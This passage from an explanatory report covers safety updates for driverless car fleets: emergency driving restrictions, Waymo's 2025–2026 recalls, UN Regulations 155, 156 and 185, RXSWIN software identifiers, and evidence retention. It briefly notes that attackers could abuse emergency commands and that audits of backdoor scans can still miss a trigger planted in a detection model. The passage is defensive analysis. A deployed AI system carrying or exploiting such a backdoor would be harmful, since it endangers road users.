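Restricting where cars drive often reduces the danger fastest. Suppose the fleet drives 200,000 motorway miles a day and the fault causes one event per 100,000 of them. If replacement software reaches the cars evenly over a week, about seven events occur. If an order to stay off motorways reaches 95% of the cars within an hour, the expected number is less than one. The maker should probably restrict or disable the model first, then install a repaired version with a higher version number. It should return to version 1 only if that version's known flaws are less dangerous than the new fault.

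These emergency commands are also a target for attackers, who might use them to strand thousands of cars or, worse, lift a necessary restriction. One precaution is to let online keys only tighten restrictions and require offline keys to lift them.

### One fault in every Waymo car

Waymo restricted where its cars could drive several times in 2026. Its recalls that year concerned safety faults, not security breaches, but they show that one software fault can affect many vehicles at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in June and amended in July, covers 3,871 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which have the defect. All of them ran driving software that could take them into a freeway construction zone at speed, whereas a badly made brake part may affect only some cars of a model.

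In April, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June listed the software remedy as still to come. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo had begun installing the remedy on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all cars capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

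The installation took two weeks, even though Waymo owns all of these cars and knows what software each one runs. The invented maker would probably need longer, because its cars belong to thousands of private owners.

Similar behaviour returned in the autumn. Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the entire driverless fleet.

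A second recall on the same day concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

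| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Waymo reported it complete in November 2025, and NHTSA is reviewing whether it was adequate |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | On all driverless-capable cars since 29 June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Software unfinished, and cars kept off freeways |
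| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for officers' hand signals | Complete since 6 November |

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest warning against treating installation as proof of repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) limits the defect to software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the fault, much like a negative flip across a whole fleet. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is the source of the vehicle count and is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026, after the remedy. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

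Waymo twice lifted its restrictions on freeway driving, and both times similar incidents followed. This suggests that lifting a restriction should require evidence at least as strong as that for a new release, including enough encounters with the kind of situation that led to the original incidents. The later incidents don't prove that the June software failed to fix the original fault, since a later release or an unfamiliar road layout could also have caused them.

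### UN Regulations 155 and 156

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards through recalls. Countries that apply UN Regulations 155 and 156 require approval before a new type of vehicle goes on sale. *UNECE R156*, a glossary entry by the software company itemis, explains that under both regulations a maker has to pass separate assessments of its organisation and of the vehicle type.

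Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires the maker to show that it manages risks from development to the end of a vehicle's use, including risks from suppliers, and that it can detect and respond to attacks. The maker must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks and show how the design protects against them.

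UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which covers software updates, requires the maker to document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those systems have type approval, and whether the update changes anything the approval depends on. The maker must also document confirmation that the update will run safely and securely and that it passed the maker's verification and validation. For version 2 of the detector, the maker would have to consider whether the test results behind the car's emergency-braking approval still cover the car.

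The regulation also requires the maker to tell the owner what an update is for, what it changes, how long it takes and which functions will be unavailable. If driving during the installation might be unsafe, the car must prevent it. When an installation fails or stops partway, the car must restore the previous version or enter a safe state, but this rule doesn't help when a model installs correctly and then fails to detect pedestrians.

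### The RXSWIN

An RXSWIN is a software identification number that is tied to one UN regulation and includes that regulation's number. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a summary on a website of regulatory documents, gives the example RX79SWIN for the steering regulation. The maker defines the RXSWIN, which represents all the software relevant to approval under that regulation, even if it runs on several ECUs. An inspector can read it from the car and compare it with the approval documents.

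An RXSWIN identifies software much less precisely than a hash. Under the original version of Regulation 156, the maker has to change it only when a software change leads to a new or extended approval. If version 2 doesn't affect an approval, cars with versions 1 and 2 could have the same RXSWIN. The RXSWIN also doesn't show whether malware has altered the weights. The maker therefore also needs the hash of each engine. Regulation 156 requires a register that links each RXSWIN to software versions and to data for checking their integrity.

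The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156 in November 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 42 parties voted in favour and none against. The amendments change how makers must use the RXSWIN. The original version let a maker declare individual software versions to the authority if the car didn't store RXSWINs. According to a working document on interpreting the 01 series, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, updating registered cars requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses during the update process, except for regulations for which the maker plans no software updates. The same document proposes deleting the duty to declare each change of software version separately, because the RXSWIN system would make it redundant.

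The details were still changing in 2026. One proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would add software identification and update rules to the regulations on braking, steering and other systems. It would also let makers seek separate software approvals for registered and new cars, which would suit a fleet containing both. Under later suggestions in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, the regulations on automated lane keeping and driver assistance would not require compliance with the 01 series. A maker therefore has to check which version of each regulation applies to each vehicle type.

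### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the World Forum adopted UN Regulation 185, its first for fully automated driving systems, and a parallel global technical regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, and must monitor and report how its vehicles perform on the road. Each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data for later review. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, which seems too early for Regulation 185 because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN Regulation.

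The rules depend less on fixed tests than older vehicle regulations do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted them told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. This approach suits learned models, which can pass any fixed list of tests and still fail elsewhere, but it depends heavily on how critically the authority reviews the maker's argument.

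Before releasing version 2 of a driverless car's detector, the maker would have to check which parts of the safety case relied on version 1. If the case cites flip tests, proofs or road miles from version 1, the maker would need to replace each item or explain why it still applies. After the release, the maker should use monitoring to test the safety case's assumptions. If the case assumes that cars recognise closed lanes, 11 closed-lane incidents in six weeks would be evidence against that assumption, and the maker should reopen the case as well as repair the software.

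GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists system updates and their thresholds, along with the practical side of in-service monitoring, among the topics for the next phase of work on the rules. A maker that retrains its model every few weeks needs thresholds to know which changes require a fresh assessment. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If adopted, such a plan could include the restrictions and replacement releases described above.

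### Approval, audit and technical proof

Type approval is a legal decision that a vehicle type may go on sale. A process audit examines how a company works, for example whether it records each update and tests it before release. Neither proves that version 2 still detects the marked stop signs or that the older computer runs the engine correctly. Even if an auditor confirms that the maker has a procedure for backdoor scans, the scans can still miss the yellow square.

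The guidance for Regulation 156 reflects this division. A proposed 2026 revision, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes how makers can demonstrate compliance through documents, presentations and audits, but it isn't mandatory. An authority can ask for engineering evidence, but it has to know which evidence to request.

Splitting the assessment between authorities can make that harder. Germany reported problems after one authority had certified a maker's management system and another had approved the vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both. The United Kingdom objected in April 2026 that this would have huge consequences for makers that use several authorities, but in May it joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in submitting a further proposal on the subject.

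The table lists who should hold the evidence for version 2. The last three rows go beyond the specific records that the UN rules name.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formal approval documents | The approval authority or its technical service, for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends | Required by Regulation 156 |
| Other material that the authority inspected for the approval | The maker, for the same period | Required by Regulation 156 |
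| Each update's purpose, affected systems and confirmation of testing | The maker | Required by Regulation 156 |
| Safety-relevant driving data | The car, which must make it available for oversight | Required by the automated-driving rules |
| Results of monitoring on the road | The maker, which reports them | Required by the automated-driving rules |
| Flip tests, renewed proofs and test results for each engine's hash | The maker, with access for the authority | Connects the approval to the files that cars run |
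| Training data and build records | The supplier, with signed copies for the maker | Helps trace a backdoor to its source |
| Attestation reports and signed answers from the roadside server | The server's operator and the maker | Neither can alter the record unnoticed |

The maker should store each engine along with its hash, and keep a working example of each onboard computer. If a car with version 1 crashes in 2036, investigators can use the hash to identify the model, but they will need the engine file and a compatible computer to find out what the model detected.
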